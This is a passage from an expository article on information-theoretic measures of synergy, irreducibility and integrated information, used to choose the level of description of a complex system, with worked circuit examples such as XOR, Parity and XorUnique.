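# Choosing the right granularity for analysing a complex system: when the whole carries information its parts do not

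## Parts, wholes and information: the background

A complex system consists of many interacting elements, such as the neurons in a brain, the genes in a cell or the members of a team. Analysing one requires choosing a level of description. A neuroscientist can follow every neuron separately, treat a cluster of neurons as a single unit, or follow the average activity of a whole region. A pattern that is plain at one level may be invisible at another, and finer descriptions need far more data.

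Scientists mostly choose a level of description by custom. Chemists study molecules, for example, and economists study markets. In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, Varley and Hoel (2021) set out the sceptical view on whether the choice has any basis beyond custom, which they call the "null hypothesis" of reductionism. It holds that the most detailed description already contains all the information, and that scientists use coarser ones only because they cannot compute with so much detail. If so, a coarser description can be easier to compute with, but it cannot add information.

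Several groups of researchers have proposed measures that test whether a whole system carries information that its parts, taken separately, do not. Griffith and Harel (2018), in *Irreducibility is Minimum Synergy Among Parts*, name the search for the most useful granularity as one application of such a test. A more recent application is in AI research. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, complain that people speak of "synergy" or "emergence" when a group of AI agents outperforms each of its members, without a shared formal criterion for disputing the claim.

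### Entropy and mutual information

All of this work rests on information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a random variable, in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x))

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and two independent flips have 2 bits. A coin with heads on both sides has none. A variable that equals 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise has 0.811 bits, less than a fair coin, because someone who always guesses 0 will usually be right.

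Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so it detects every kind of dependence, including curved relationships that ordinary correlation can miss entirely. *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of this approach to emergence, recommends reading mutual information as the strength of the evidence for a statistical model in which the two variables are coupled. A positive value does not mean that X sends anything to Y.

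To apply this to a system, we treat its smallest units, or *elements*, as random variables X₁ to Xₙ. A *part* is one element, or several taken jointly, but not all of them. The *whole* is all the elements taken jointly, and the *target*, Y, is the variable they carry information about, such as an output or the system's own next state. A system of n elements has 2ⁿ − 2 parts, so three elements give 6 parts and ten give 1,022. The analyst has to choose the elements before measuring anything, and the answer depends on that choice. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) stress in *Reconciling emergences* that their own measure detects emergence only relative to a given division of the system into elements.

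The standard example is the exclusive-or (XOR). Two elements, X₁ and X₂, are independent fair bits, and the target Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who sees only X₁ still cannot predict Y, because Y then depends on X₂, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The observer's uncertainty about Y stays at 1 bit, so I(X₁;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The same is true of X₂ alone. An observer who sees both bits knows Y for certain, so I(X₁X₂;Y) = 1 bit. A researcher who screened the elements one at a time would discard both, even though together they determine the target.

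### Why subtracting the sum fails

People say that a whole is more than the sum of its parts, and it is tempting to turn the saying into a formula by subtracting the information in each element from the information in the whole:

I(X₁…Xₙ;Y) − [I(X₁;Y) + … + I(Xₙ;Y)]

For XOR this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is correct. Now suppose that both elements and the target are copies of the same fair bit. The whole carries 1 bit about the target, and so does each element, so the formula gives 1 − 2 = −1. A sensible measure would return zero, because the elements provide no information jointly that each doesn't provide alone. The result is negative because the sum counts the same bit twice, and with ten copies it would be −9.

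An analyst who gets a negative number at least knows that something is wrong. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, combined the two examples into a case that gives no such sign. Each element consists of a letter, which is the same in both, and a digit, which is an independent fair bit. The target consists of the shared letter and the XOR of the two digits, so it has 2 bits of entropy, and the two elements together determine both. Either element alone reveals only the letter, which is 1 bit. The formula subtracts the letter's bit twice and returns 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, even though the XOR bit is available only from both elements together.

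Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, had found the same fault in an older quantity, interaction information, which equals this difference for two elements and a target. Its negative values had long puzzled researchers. Williams and Beer explained them as the result of mixing duplicated information with joint information in a single number.

To fix this, Griffith and Koch propose replacing the sum with a union. The *union information* of a collection of parts is the information about the target that the parts carry when each works separately, with duplicates counted once. The *irreducibility* of the whole to a stated collection of parts is the whole's information minus their union information. For the two copies, the union information is 1 bit, so the irreducibility is 1 − 1 = 0. For XOR, the union information is zero, which leaves the full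 bit. For the combined system, it is the 1 bit of the letter, which leaves the 1 bit of the XOR. The parts in the collection need not be single elements, and Griffith and Harel distinguish four choices of collection.

Shannon's theory contains no formula for union information. It cannot be less than the information the best single part carries, or more than the whole carries. These limits don't fix its exact value, so researchers have proposed competing definitions.

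### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

When a whole has two elements, the information they carry about a target divides into four pieces: synergy, redundancy and the unique information of each element. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first two with a pair of letters. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, a reader needs both to get the message. This is *synergy*, information about the target that is available only from several sources jointly. If both letters contain the same message in plain words, the information is *redundancy*, which each source carries on its own. If one letter contains the message and the other is blank, the first has *unique information*, which the other lacks.

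Williams and Beer turned this into a framework, partial information decomposition or PID, in which the pieces add up to ordinary mutual information. Write R for the redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for the two unique pieces and S for the synergy:

I(X₁X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) uses an analogy with sets. The two elements are overlapping circles, R is the overlap, and U₁ and U₂ are the crescents on either side. The union information is everything inside at least one circle, R + U₁ + U₂. Synergy is the information in the whole that lies outside both circles, so for two elements it is the same as irreducibility.

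An analyst with enough data can estimate the three quantities on the left, but this gives only three equations for four unknowns, so the system has no unique solution. According to *From Babel to Boole* (2023), researchers generally agree that there should be these four pieces; the difficulty is the missing fourth equation. Once any one piece is fixed, the other three can be found by subtraction.

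A little algebra makes the shortage easier to see. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first leaves

S − R = I(X₁X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

The right-hand side is the whole-minus-sum formula that failed earlier. That formula therefore measures synergy minus redundancy rather than synergy alone, and the data determine only the difference, not the two amounts.

If no piece may be negative, these equations are sometimes enough to determine R. For XOR, R must be 0 because neither element carries any information to share, and for the two copies it must be 1. In ordinary systems, the equations can leave a range of values. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when two fair input bits are both 1. Its output has an entropy of 0.811 bits and each input alone carries 0.311 bits about it, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits. Redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits,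 with synergy rising alongside it from 0.189 to 0.5 bits.

| System (values in bits) | Whole | Sum of elements | Whole minus sum | Union information | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared letter plus XOR | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.811 | 0.623 | 0.189 | 0.311 to 0.623 | 0.189 to 0.5 |

The third row also needs a judgement, because the equations alone allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit. The table gives 1 because the two elements hold literal copies of the letter. Redundancy in the AND gate has no equally obvious value, since the two inputs are independent of each other.

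The shortage of equations gets worse as sources are added. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives 2ⁿ − 1 equations for n sources, while the number of pieces follows the Dedekind numbers, which grow extremely fast. Three sources give 7 equations for 18 pieces, and four give 15 for 166. Some pieces are hybrids, such as information available either from one source alone or from two others jointly. Most researchers make up for the missing equations by adding a definition of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches so far and report no consensus on which is best.

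### Two meanings of "coarser"

An analyst who finds a great deal of synergy between two elements might conclude that the description should be coarser. Making it coarser could mean either of two operations.

*Grouping* treats several elements as one joint unit. Two fair bits become one variable with the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the entropy is still 2 bits. The description has fewer units but loses no information. Griffith and Harel form their parts this way.

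*Coarse-graining* maps several detailed states onto a single coarse one. Replacing the two bits with their sum, for example, turns both 01 and 10 into 1. The three remaining states have an entropy of 1.5 bits, and a sum of 1 does not show which bit was on. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines coarse-graining this way and also requires that swapping the states of two merged elements leave the coarse state unchanged. His example from physics is temperature, where many arrangements of molecular movement share one value. A *macro variable* is a summary computed from the detailed state, such as a sum, an average or a parity.

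Writers in both camps use the word "group", which adds to the confusion. Hoel groups elements into a macro-element, which merges some of their states, while Griffith and Harel group elements into a joint variable that keeps every state distinct.

How much information a coarse-graining loses depends on the target. If the target is the XOR of the two bits, their sum carries the full 1 bit of information about it, because the sum equals 1 exactly when the bits differ. If the target is the first bit, the pair carries 1 bit and the sum only half a bit. A sum of 0 or 2 determines the first bit, but a sum of 1, which comes up half the time, gives no information about it.

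A summary never carries more information about a target than the thing it summarises, as long as the input distribution is fixed. This is called the *data-processing inequality*. Rosas and colleagues build the same condition into their definition of a macro variable, which must not improve predictions of the future for anyone who already knows the system's complete present state. The inequality also applies when the analyst summarises the future as well as the past. Varley and Hoel accept that coarse-graining never increases the total mutual information between a system's past and its future.

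The sceptic's null hypothesis looks very strong at this point, so anyone who claims that a coarser description is more informative must be making a different comparison. One possibility is to change the input distribution. Suppose an analyst merges seven of a system's eight states into one and then sets each of the two remaining states equally often. The eighth state now comes up half the time instead of one time in eight, and the inequality no longer applies to the comparison. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that the overall advantage of the coarse description disappears when the states keep the frequencies that an observer would see, an objection that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had also raised. The other possibility is to compare the whole, or a macro variable, with the parts taken separately instead of with the complete detailed state.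 XOR shows that the whole can carry more information than the parts taken separately without violating the inequality.

### Four positions on the right level

Griffith and Harel treat a group of elements as irreducible to the extent that they jointly carry information about a target that their parts, working separately, do not. In integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, integration is how strongly a system holds together across its weakest cut, the division into parts that makes the least difference to it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) selects the grain at which this integration is greatest. Hoel looks for stronger causes at a coarser level and prefers the description with the highest effective information, which is the mutual information between a system's present and next state when every present state is set equally often. Others judge macro variables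 by prediction. Rosas and colleagues test whether a variable predicts the system's future beyond what the parts predict separately. Another criterion is closure, which is central to *Software in the natural world* (2024). A macro variable has closure when its own past predicts its future as well as the full detailed state would.

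## Irreducibility: what is lost when the parts work separately

Griffith and Harel start from a task that several agents perform together, and ask whether the agents would do worse if each worked separately. In their example, the task is to put out a fire. Hydrogen and oxygen in the same container feed the flames, but bonded as water they put the fire out. Griffith and Harel call the joint action irreducible, not the agents. In their mathematics, the agents are the elements X₁ to Xₙ, and the action is always to predict a target Y.

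Irreducibility depends on the target as well as the parts. Two fair bits are irreducible if the target is their XOR, but if the target is a copy of the first bit, an analyst who studies the bits one at a time misses nothing. A granularity chosen with these measures therefore fits one question about a system, and a different question may need a different granularity.

To turn the definition of irreducibility into a general formula, Griffith and Harel add a maximum:

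irreducibility = I(X₁…Xₙ;Y) − max I∪(P₁,…,Pₘ;Y)

Here I∪ is the union information, and P₁ to Pₘ are the parts in a collection. The maximum is over every collection the analyst allows. Suppose one division of a system preserves 1.5 of the whole's 2 bits and another preserves all 2. The maximum is then 2 bits, so the irreducibility is zero. A positive irreducibility means that even the best allowed division loses some of the whole's information.

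### Four classes of parts

The result depends on which collections the analyst allows, and Griffith and Harel distinguish four classes.

The weakest test allows only the single elements and gives *information beyond the elements* (IbE). *Quantifying Synergistic Information*, Griffith's 2014 doctoral thesis, contains the same four measures. It classifies 8 of the 18 PID pieces for three elements as synergistic, meaning that no single element carries them. IbE is the sum of those 8 pieces.

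With *information beyond disjoint parts* (IbDp), the analyst can group elements into parts, as long as no element belongs to more than one. Elements in the same part can combine their information freely, but elements in different parts cannot. IbDp was inspired by integrated information, which involves searching for the weakest cut.

*Information beyond two parts* (Ib2p) uses exactly two parts, which may overlap. For example, the parts could be X₁X₂ and X₂X₃, which share X₂.

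*Information beyond all parts* (IbAp) is the information that remains after accounting for all 2ⁿ − 2 parts at once, with each part still working separately. Only the full set of elements has this information, which is a single piece of the PID.

The four values always come in the same order:

IbAp ≤ Ib2p ≤ IbDp ≤ IbE

The strictest notion of irreducibility gives the smallest number because it gives the parts the most ways to match the whole, and whatever they match is subtracted from the total. Dividing a system into its single elements is one way of dividing it into disjoint parts, so the best disjoint division recovers at least as much as the elements do. Allowing two parts to overlap never reduces what they recover, and using every part at once includes every possible pair. The elements of a system with an IbAp of 0.1 bits and an IbE of 1 bit therefore do not necessarily interact weakly,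 since most of the interaction may involve fewer than all of them.

With two elements, the only parts are the individual elements, so all four measures equal ordinary synergy. Each measure equals 1 bit for XOR.

None of the four measures includes a formula for union information. Griffith and Harel instead list conditions that a union measure has to meet. It must never be negative or exceed the information in the whole, and for a single part it must equal ordinary mutual information. Relabelling or reordering the parts must not change it. The most important condition is monotonicity, which means that adding a part to a collection never lowers the union information, and adding a part that lies inside one already there leaves it unchanged. Griffith and Harel expect their measures to become more useful once researchers agree on a union measure, but later inconsistency theorems have made such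 agreement more doubtful.

### How the proofs shrink the search

Computing IbDp and Ib2p directly from their definitions requires a large search. Ten elements can be divided into two or more disjoint parts in 115,974 ways, and they can form 521,731 pairs of parts. Monotonicity makes most of this search unnecessary.

Any division into disjoint parts S, T₁,…,Tₖ can be turned into a two-way split {S, Q} by merging all the T parts into one part, Q. Adding the T parts to {S, Q} does not change the union information, because each of them lies inside Q. Removing Q from this larger collection cannot raise the union information, so {S, T₁,…,Tₖ} has at most as much as {S, Q}. The analyst therefore needs to check only two-way splits. A system of n elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 of them. Placing each element on one side or the other gives 2ⁿ assignments, halving this removes mirror images, and subtracting one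 removes the case where one side is empty.

Enlarging a part in a pair never loses information, because the larger part contains everything in the smaller one. The analyst can therefore enlarge both parts until each contains all the elements but one. Griffith and Harel call such a part an "Almost"; a plainer name is a *leave-one-out part*. Aᵢ denotes the part that lacks only Xᵢ. The two parts should lack different elements, because listing the same part twice adds no information. This leaves n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

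The proof for IbAp is the shortest. Every part lacks at least one element, so every part lies inside a leave-one-out part. The analyst can drop all the smaller parts without changing the union information, and only the n leave-one-out parts remain.

After these reductions the four formulas are:

IbE = I(X₁…Xₙ;Y) − I∪(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

IbDp = I(X₁…Xₙ;Y) − max I∪(S, all elements outside S;Y)

Ib2p = I(X₁…Xₙ;Y) − max I∪(Aᵢ,Aⱼ;Y), with i ≠ j

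IbAp = I(X₁…Xₙ;Y) − I∪(A₁,…,Aₙ;Y)

| Measure | Allowed for ten elements | Left to check after the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| IbE | One collection of 10 elements | The same |
| IbDp | 115,974 divisions | 511 two-way splits |
| Ib2p | 521,731 pairs of parts | 45 pairs of leave-one-out parts |
| IbAp | One collection of 1,022 parts | One collection of 10 leave-one-out parts |

IbDp still requires the largest search as systems grow. With twenty elements, it requires checking 524,287 splits, compared with 190 pairs for Ib2p. The proofs don't make the parts themselves smaller. Leaving out one of twenty binary elements gives a part with 524,288 possible states, and an analyst needs enough data to estimate how each state relates to the target.

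### Circuits that separate the four measures

Griffith and Harel built four small circuits to show that the measures differ. Each has three elements, so its leave-one-out parts are the three pairs X₁X₂, X₁X₃ and X₂X₃.

In XorUnique, X₁ and X₂ are fair bits, and X₃ is a letter that is equally likely to be "a" or "A". The target is the XOR of the two bits followed by the letter, so the whole carries 2 bits about it. X₃ alone determines the letter, but neither X₁ nor X₂ alone gives any information about the target, so the separate elements recover 1 bit and IbE is 2 − 1 = 1. Splitting the system into X₁X₂ and X₃ recovers both bits, because the first part determines the XOR and the second determines the letter. IbDp is therefore 2 − 2 = 0, and so are Ib2p and IbAp, neither of which can exceed IbDp. Griffith and Harel compare this with a group of a hundred agents in which 99 cooperate and one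 does not. The group cannot be reduced to its individual members, but it can be reduced to a team of 99 and a team of one.

The calculation assumes that two parts share no information about the target if they determine different, independent bits of it. The PID equations alone don't require this assumption, though it seems obvious here, and some measures of redundancy give a nonzero value in such cases.

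In DoubleXor, X₂ holds two fair bits, and X₁ and X₃ hold one each. The left bit of the target is the XOR of X₁ with the first bit of X₂, and the right bit is the XOR of X₃ with the second bit of X₂. No single element gives any information about the target, so IbE is the full 2 bits. A disjoint split can pair X₂ with X₁ to determine the left bit or with X₃ to determine the right bit, but it can't do both. The best split therefore recovers 1 bit, and IbDp is 1 bit. If the parts can overlap, X₁X₂ and X₂X₃ together recover both bits, so Ib2p and IbAp are zero.

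TripleXor extends the pattern to all three pairs. Each element has two fair bits, one for each of its two neighbours, and each pair determines a different bit of the 3-bit target. The elements alone recover nothing, so IbE is 3 bits. Any disjoint split keeps only one pair together and recovers 1 bit, so IbDp is 2 bits. Two overlapping pairs recover 2 bits, so Ib2p is 1 bit. All three pairs recover the whole target, so IbAp is zero.

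The last circuit is three-bit Parity. Its three elements are fair bits, and the target is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows two of the bits still has only an even chance of guessing the target correctly, because it also depends on the third. No single element or pair carries any information about the target, and all four measures equal 1.

| System (values in bits) | Whole | IbE | IbDp | Ib2p | IbAp | Granularity this suggests |
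|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Single elements |
| Two separate bits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Single elements |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The whole pair |
| XorUnique | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Separate blocks, X₁X₂ and X₃ |
| DoubleXor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Two overlapping groups |
| TripleXor | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Three overlapping groups |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The whole |

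The first two rows come from Griffith's thesis, where they serve as controls. In the second row, the target consists of the two independent bits, and each element determines one of them.

### From a profile to a granularity

The last column of the table is an inference from the definitions. Griffith and Harel give no rule for choosing a granularity from four numbers.

A natural rule is to read the values from IbE to IbAp and look for the first zero. If IbE is zero, the analyst can study the elements one by one. If IbDp is the first zero, the system falls into separate blocks, and the split that achieved the maximum shows where one boundary runs. If the first zero is at Ib2p or IbAp, no set of separate blocks is enough, and the analyst needs groups that share members. If IbAp is positive, some of the information is available only from the whole. Estimates from real data will rarely be exactly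 zero, so the analyst would look at the drops between the values instead. A large drop from IbE to IbDp means that grouping elements into blocks recovers most of the information that the single elements miss.

This rule has at least three problems. The first is that it depends heavily on what counts as an element. In DoubleXor, X₂ holds two unrelated bits. If the analyst listed them as two elements, the circuit would split into two separate XORs, and the profile would change from 2, 1, 0, 0 to 2, 0, 0, 0. The overlap came from the initial description. TripleXor splits in the same way. Other overlaps cannot be removed by a finer description. If X₂ is a single bit that feeds both XORs, the profile is again 2, 1, 0, 0, but X₂ cannot be split further.

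Another problem is that taking the maximum never favours smaller blocks, because merging parts never reduces the information they recover. The proof that two-way splits are sufficient relies on the same fact. In a system of three unrelated XORs, separating one XOR from the other two recovers all the information, and so does splitting the system into three. An analyst who stops at the first successful split might conclude that four elements form one block when they are really two blocks of two. Repeating the test inside each block fixes this.

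The third concerns IbAp, which an irrelevant element can reduce to zero. If we add a fourth coin to Parity that doesn't affect the target, the original three form a leave-one-out part that completely determines the target. The profile then drops from 1, 1, 1, 1 to 1, 0, 0, 0, even though the three-way interaction hasn't changed. An IbAp of zero means only that groups smaller than the whole are enough, and in a system of a hundred elements those groups might have two members or ninety-nine.

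### Grading synergy by group size

A full PID would show how large the groups are, but with eight elements it has about 56 sextillion pieces. Varley (2024), in *A scalable, synergy-first backbone decomposition of higher-order structures in complex systems*, considers it infeasible for more than five elements. Two groups of researchers have instead proposed a "backbone", which has one number for each group size, so n numbers for n elements.

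Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, take their definition of synergy from research on data privacy. In their setup, the owner of a dataset wants to publish a statistic, V, that helps other people predict Y but is statistically independent of each protected part of the data. The owner computes V from the data, possibly adding some randomness. If the data are two independent fair bits and both are protected, the owner can publish their XOR, which gives information about the pair but none about either bit alone. Rosas and colleagues define synergy as the largest amount of information about Y that the owner can disclose this way, and they show that standard linear programming can compute it.

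To get the backbone, they protect every group of a given size:

Bₘ = max I(V;Y), where V is independent of every group of m elements

With no protection at all, the owner can publish everything, so B₀ is the information in the whole. Protecting all n elements jointly rules out every useful statistic, so Bₙ is zero. Protecting larger groups also protects the smaller groups inside them, so the values can only fall as m rises. The size of each fall is one term of the backbone:

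bₘ = Bₘ₋₁ − Bₘ

The terms b₁ to bₙ are never negative and add up to the information in the whole. Each can be read as the information that becomes available when the owner goes from protecting groups of m elements to protecting only groups of m − 1.

Rosas and colleagues also prove that Bₘ cannot exceed the information in the whole minus the information in the best group of m elements. This upper bound often makes the optimisation unnecessary, because if the analyst can find a statistic that reaches it, no other can do better.

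Three-bit Parity shows how this works. The whole carries 1 bit, so B₀ = 1. For B₁, the owner has to protect each element. The parity itself is independent of each element, so the owner can publish it, and it carries the full bit. B₁ is therefore 1. For B₂, the owner has to protect every pair. The parity is still safe, since it is independent of any two of the bits, and the ceiling is 1 − 0 = 1. So B₂ is also 1. B₃ is zero, because now V has to be independent of all three elements together. The backbone is

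b₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, b₂ = 1 − 1 = 0, b₃ = 1 − 0 = 1

All the information is at size three, and adding the irrelevant fourth coin doesn't change that. The parity of the first three bits is still independent of every pair, so B₂ stays at 1. Protecting every group of three now includes protecting the three elements that determine the target, so B₃ is zero. That gives b₃ = 1 and b₄ = 0. The main advantage of a graded measure is that it still shows this information when the coin is added, whereas IbAp fell to zero.

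Rosas and colleagues tested the backbone on simulated systems of spins, variables that point up or down and influence one another in groups of a fixed size. In each system, only one term of the backbone differed from zero, so the terms tracked the size of the groups in which the spins interacted. The researchers had no proof that this always happens.

The backbone works less well when the target has several independent bits. In the control with two separate bits, each element determines one bit of the target. Griffith gives this system zero synergy, but Rosas and colleagues give it 1 bit, because the owner can publish the XOR of the two elements, which is also a fact about the target. They defend this result on the grounds that the target is a copy of the elements. They prove that the synergy elements have about themselves limits the synergy they could have about any other target, so the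 1 bit measures the pair's capacity for synergy.

XorUnique shows why this matters for granularity. The overall parity of its three elements is independent of every pair, and anyone who knows the target can compute it by combining the XOR bit with the letter. The owner can therefore disclose 1 bit while protecting all the pairs, and the backbone is b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 1. X₁X₂ and X₃ predict the target perfectly when they work separately, which is why IbDp was zero, but an analyst who used the backbone to choose a group size would wrongly conclude that the three elements have to stay together.

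The AND gate shows another difference from the PID. Its synergy under the disclosure measure is 0.311 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits that the two inputs cannot disclose without compromising at least one of them. That remainder cannot be redundancy in the PID's sense, since each input carries only 0.311 bits. Rosas and colleagues also compared their synergy with five other measures on randomly generated systems. Four of the five correlated with one another above 0.94, while the disclosure measure's correlations with the others were around 0.70, and it tended to find less synergy. It is a well-defined measure of what someone can safely publish, but that is not quite the same as how much information is lost when the parts work separately.

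### Grading synergy by failure

Varley imagines an observer who reads the state of a system through a separate sensor for each element. If one sensor fails, the observer loses any information that depends on all of them, no matter which one failed. Varley therefore measures synergy as the smallest loss that a single failure can cause.

He begins with the surprise of a particular state x, h(x) = log₂ (1 / p(x)), whose average is the entropy. If a set of a elements fails, the observer is left with the surprise of the remaining ones. The synergy at level a is

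sₐ(x) = min [h(x) − h(x without the failed set)]

where the minimum runs over all sets of a elements. Since the failure of two elements does at least as much damage as the failure of one, these values never fall as a rises, and the increases between them form the backbone. Level 1 contains the most fragile information, which no single failure spares. Varley's numbering therefore runs in the opposite direction to that of Rosas and colleagues, whose last term contains the information that needs every element.

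For XOR, Varley treats the two inputs and the output as a system of three elements and compares it with a baseline in which all eight combinations are equally likely. In the baseline, each state has 3 bits of surprise and each failure removes 1 bit, so the three levels are 1, 1, 1. Under XOR, only four combinations occur, each with 2 bits of surprise. The first failure removes nothing, because any two of the variables determine the third. The second and third failures remove 1 bit each, so the levels are 0, 1, 1. Subtracting these from the baseline leaves 1, 0, 0. XOR therefore adds 1 bit of structure, which any single failure destroys.

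Terms can become negative after such a subtraction. When both inputs of an AND gate are 1, the output is also 1, and Varley gets terms of 1, 1 and −1 for that state. An output of 1 reveals both inputs, so an observer who loses the inputs still knows the whole state. All 2 bits of surprise are therefore at the third level, where the baseline has only 1 bit.

For a target Y, Varley compares the distribution of the elements before and after someone learns Y. In Parity, the levels are 1, 1, 1 before and 0, 1, 1 after. Subtracting the second set from the first gives 1, 0, 0, so the whole bit is at the most fragile level, as it is with the disclosure backbone and IbAp.

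The irrelevant fourth coin causes trouble here too. Varley's formula still places 1 bit at level 1, as though every single failure would cost it, even though losing the fourth coin costs no information about the target. The formula looks for the least harmful failure in each of the two distributions separately, and the answers need not be the same element. Someone who wants the literal cost of a failure can calculate it directly:

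smallest loss = min [I(X₁…Xₙ;Y) − I(Aᵢ;Y)]

This is zero when one of the elements is irrelevant and 1 bit for the original Parity. It is also an upper limit on IbAp, because the union information of all the leave-one-out parts is at least as large as the information in the most informative part. The limit can be calculated without choosing a definition of union information. If some element can be removed without losing information, IbAp is zero under every union measure that meets Griffith and Harel's conditions.

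However, the limit can be far too high. In XorUnique, the observer loses the letter without X₃, and loses the XOR without X₁ or X₂. Each failure loses 1 bit, so the smallest loss is 1 bit, although IbAp is zero. The minimum compares only the sizes of the losses, not which information was lost. Varley's own formula also gives XorUnique 1 bit at its most fragile level. That answer is sensible for an engineer who wants to know how much information any breakdown will lose, but it is misleading for choosing a granularity, because the elements form two blocks that each provide their information without the other.

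Varley suggests applying the same idea to quantities other than information. In a random network of ten nodes and nineteen links, he measured how easily a signal spreads and how much of this depended on every link being intact. That part was roughly one ten-thousandth of the total, because signals could nearly always take another route. Just-in-time supply chains may be at the other extreme, since one late shipment can stop production.

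He also acknowledges that his backbone does not show which elements are involved. Neither does the disclosure backbone, since it protects all groups of a given size at once. From either one, an analyst could learn that a system of thirty elements contains a three-way interaction without learning which three elements interact. To find them, the analyst would have to go back to comparing particular groups, as in the search behind IbDp.

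## Integrated information: the weakest cut and the strongest grain

Integrated information theory (IIT) has a procedure for finding which elements belong together and selecting the scale at which to describe them. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed IIT as a theory of consciousness that identifies an experience with the causal structure of a maximally irreducible system. But the procedure applies to any network with a finite number of states, provided the analyst knows how the network responds when set to each state.

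In IIT, the target is the system's own past and future. Like IbDp, the theory compares the whole with disjoint parts, but it does so by cutting the connections between those parts. The resulting quantity, φ (phi), depends on the system's state.

### From one cut to φ

Consider two nodes, A and B, that copy each other at every step, and suppose both are on. The procedure in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* begins by finding the next state that the present one favours most strongly. Let p be the probability of a possible next state given the present one, and let q be its average probability when all present states are equally likely. The analyst selects the next state with the highest *intrinsic information*:

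intrinsic information = p log₂ (p / q)

The copying nodes are certain to be on again, so p = 1. If the present state were random, both would be on a quarter of the time, so q = 1/4 and the intrinsic information is log₂ 4 = 2 *ibits*. An ibit differs from Shannon's bit because the formula covers one state, weighted by its probability, rather than averaging over all states. The analyst selects a previous state in a similar way.

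The next step is to cut the system into disjoint parts. For each part, the analyst severs the incoming connections, the outgoing ones or both, and replaces whatever they carried with random noise. If the selected state has probability p_cut after the cut, then

loss = p log₂ (p / p_cut)

The analyst calculates one loss for the next state and another for the previous state, and keeps the smaller. Cutting the connection from B to A makes A's next state a coin flip, so p_cut = 1/2 and the loss is 1 ibit. Cutting both connections lowers p_cut to 1/4 and raises the loss to 2 ibits.

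The *minimum partition* is the cut that causes the smallest loss relative to its size. To find it, the analyst divides each cut's loss by the largest number of connections that such a cut could sever. This division lets the search find a narrow bridge between two large groups, where it would otherwise tend to cut off single elements because they have few connections to lose. φ is the loss at the minimum partition before this division. For the copying nodes, the one-way and two-way cuts both lose 1 ibit per connection, and IIT breaks such ties in favour of the larger total loss, so φ = 2.

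One-way cuts matter because, in IIT, a part must both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it. If A copies B but B does not depend on A, cutting from A to B changes nothing, so φ is zero. More generally, φ is zero unless every element can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. Two bits and their XOR, treated as a system of three elements, have a φ of zero despite their full bit of synergy, because the output never feeds back to the inputs.

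### From φ to a grain

The analyst then repeats the calculation for every set of elements that might form a system, holding the elements outside the set in their current states. Where candidate sets overlap, the analyst selects the one with the largest φ. In a three-element example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, one element alone has a φ of 0.06, the same element with a second has 0.17, and all three together have 0.13. The analyst therefore selects the pair and treats the third element as part of its surroundings.

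IIT chooses the grain by the same rule. The elements could be brain regions, neurons or molecules, and one update could last a millisecond or several minutes. A neuron could have two states, silent and active, or 256 states, one for each possible number of spikes in an interval. In principle, the analyst calculates φ for every description and keeps the one with the largest φ. This involves coarse-graining as well as grouping, since a macro unit usually has fewer states than the elements inside it.

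A set of elements can serve as a macro unit only if, treated as a system in its own right, it has a higher φ than any smaller set of elements inside it. Without this rule, according to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, it would be possible to "make something out of nothing". Suppose an analyst merges two elements that never interact, and the merged unit raises the φ of a larger system. The increase would come from the analyst's labelling. The rule excludes this pair because its φ is zero. The rule compares a unit only with the smaller sets inside it, so the larger system it belongs to can have a higher φ.

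*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016), which uses an earlier version of the theory, describes two ways that merging elements can raise integrated information. One is to average many similar noisy elements, because their average may be more predictable than any one of them. Averaging works badly for something like a neuron, whose molecules have very different functions. The other way, used for such cases, is to group elements into a *black box*, which takes its state from its output element at a set time and hides everything else. Black boxes can share more inputs and outputs than the elements inside them do, so a network of boxes can be harder to cut apart.

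*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the second route with a simulated agent that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others, with 97.7% accuracy. At the fine level, the agent's network consists of 72 logic gates. At the coarse level, it has two sensors and five black boxes of 10 to 17 gates each, and four updates of the gates make one update of the boxes. Integrated information was higher at the coarse level. However, the researchers had built the gates to reproduce a small existing network, so they did not have to discover the coarse level in an unfamiliar system.

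### When the noise level decides the grain

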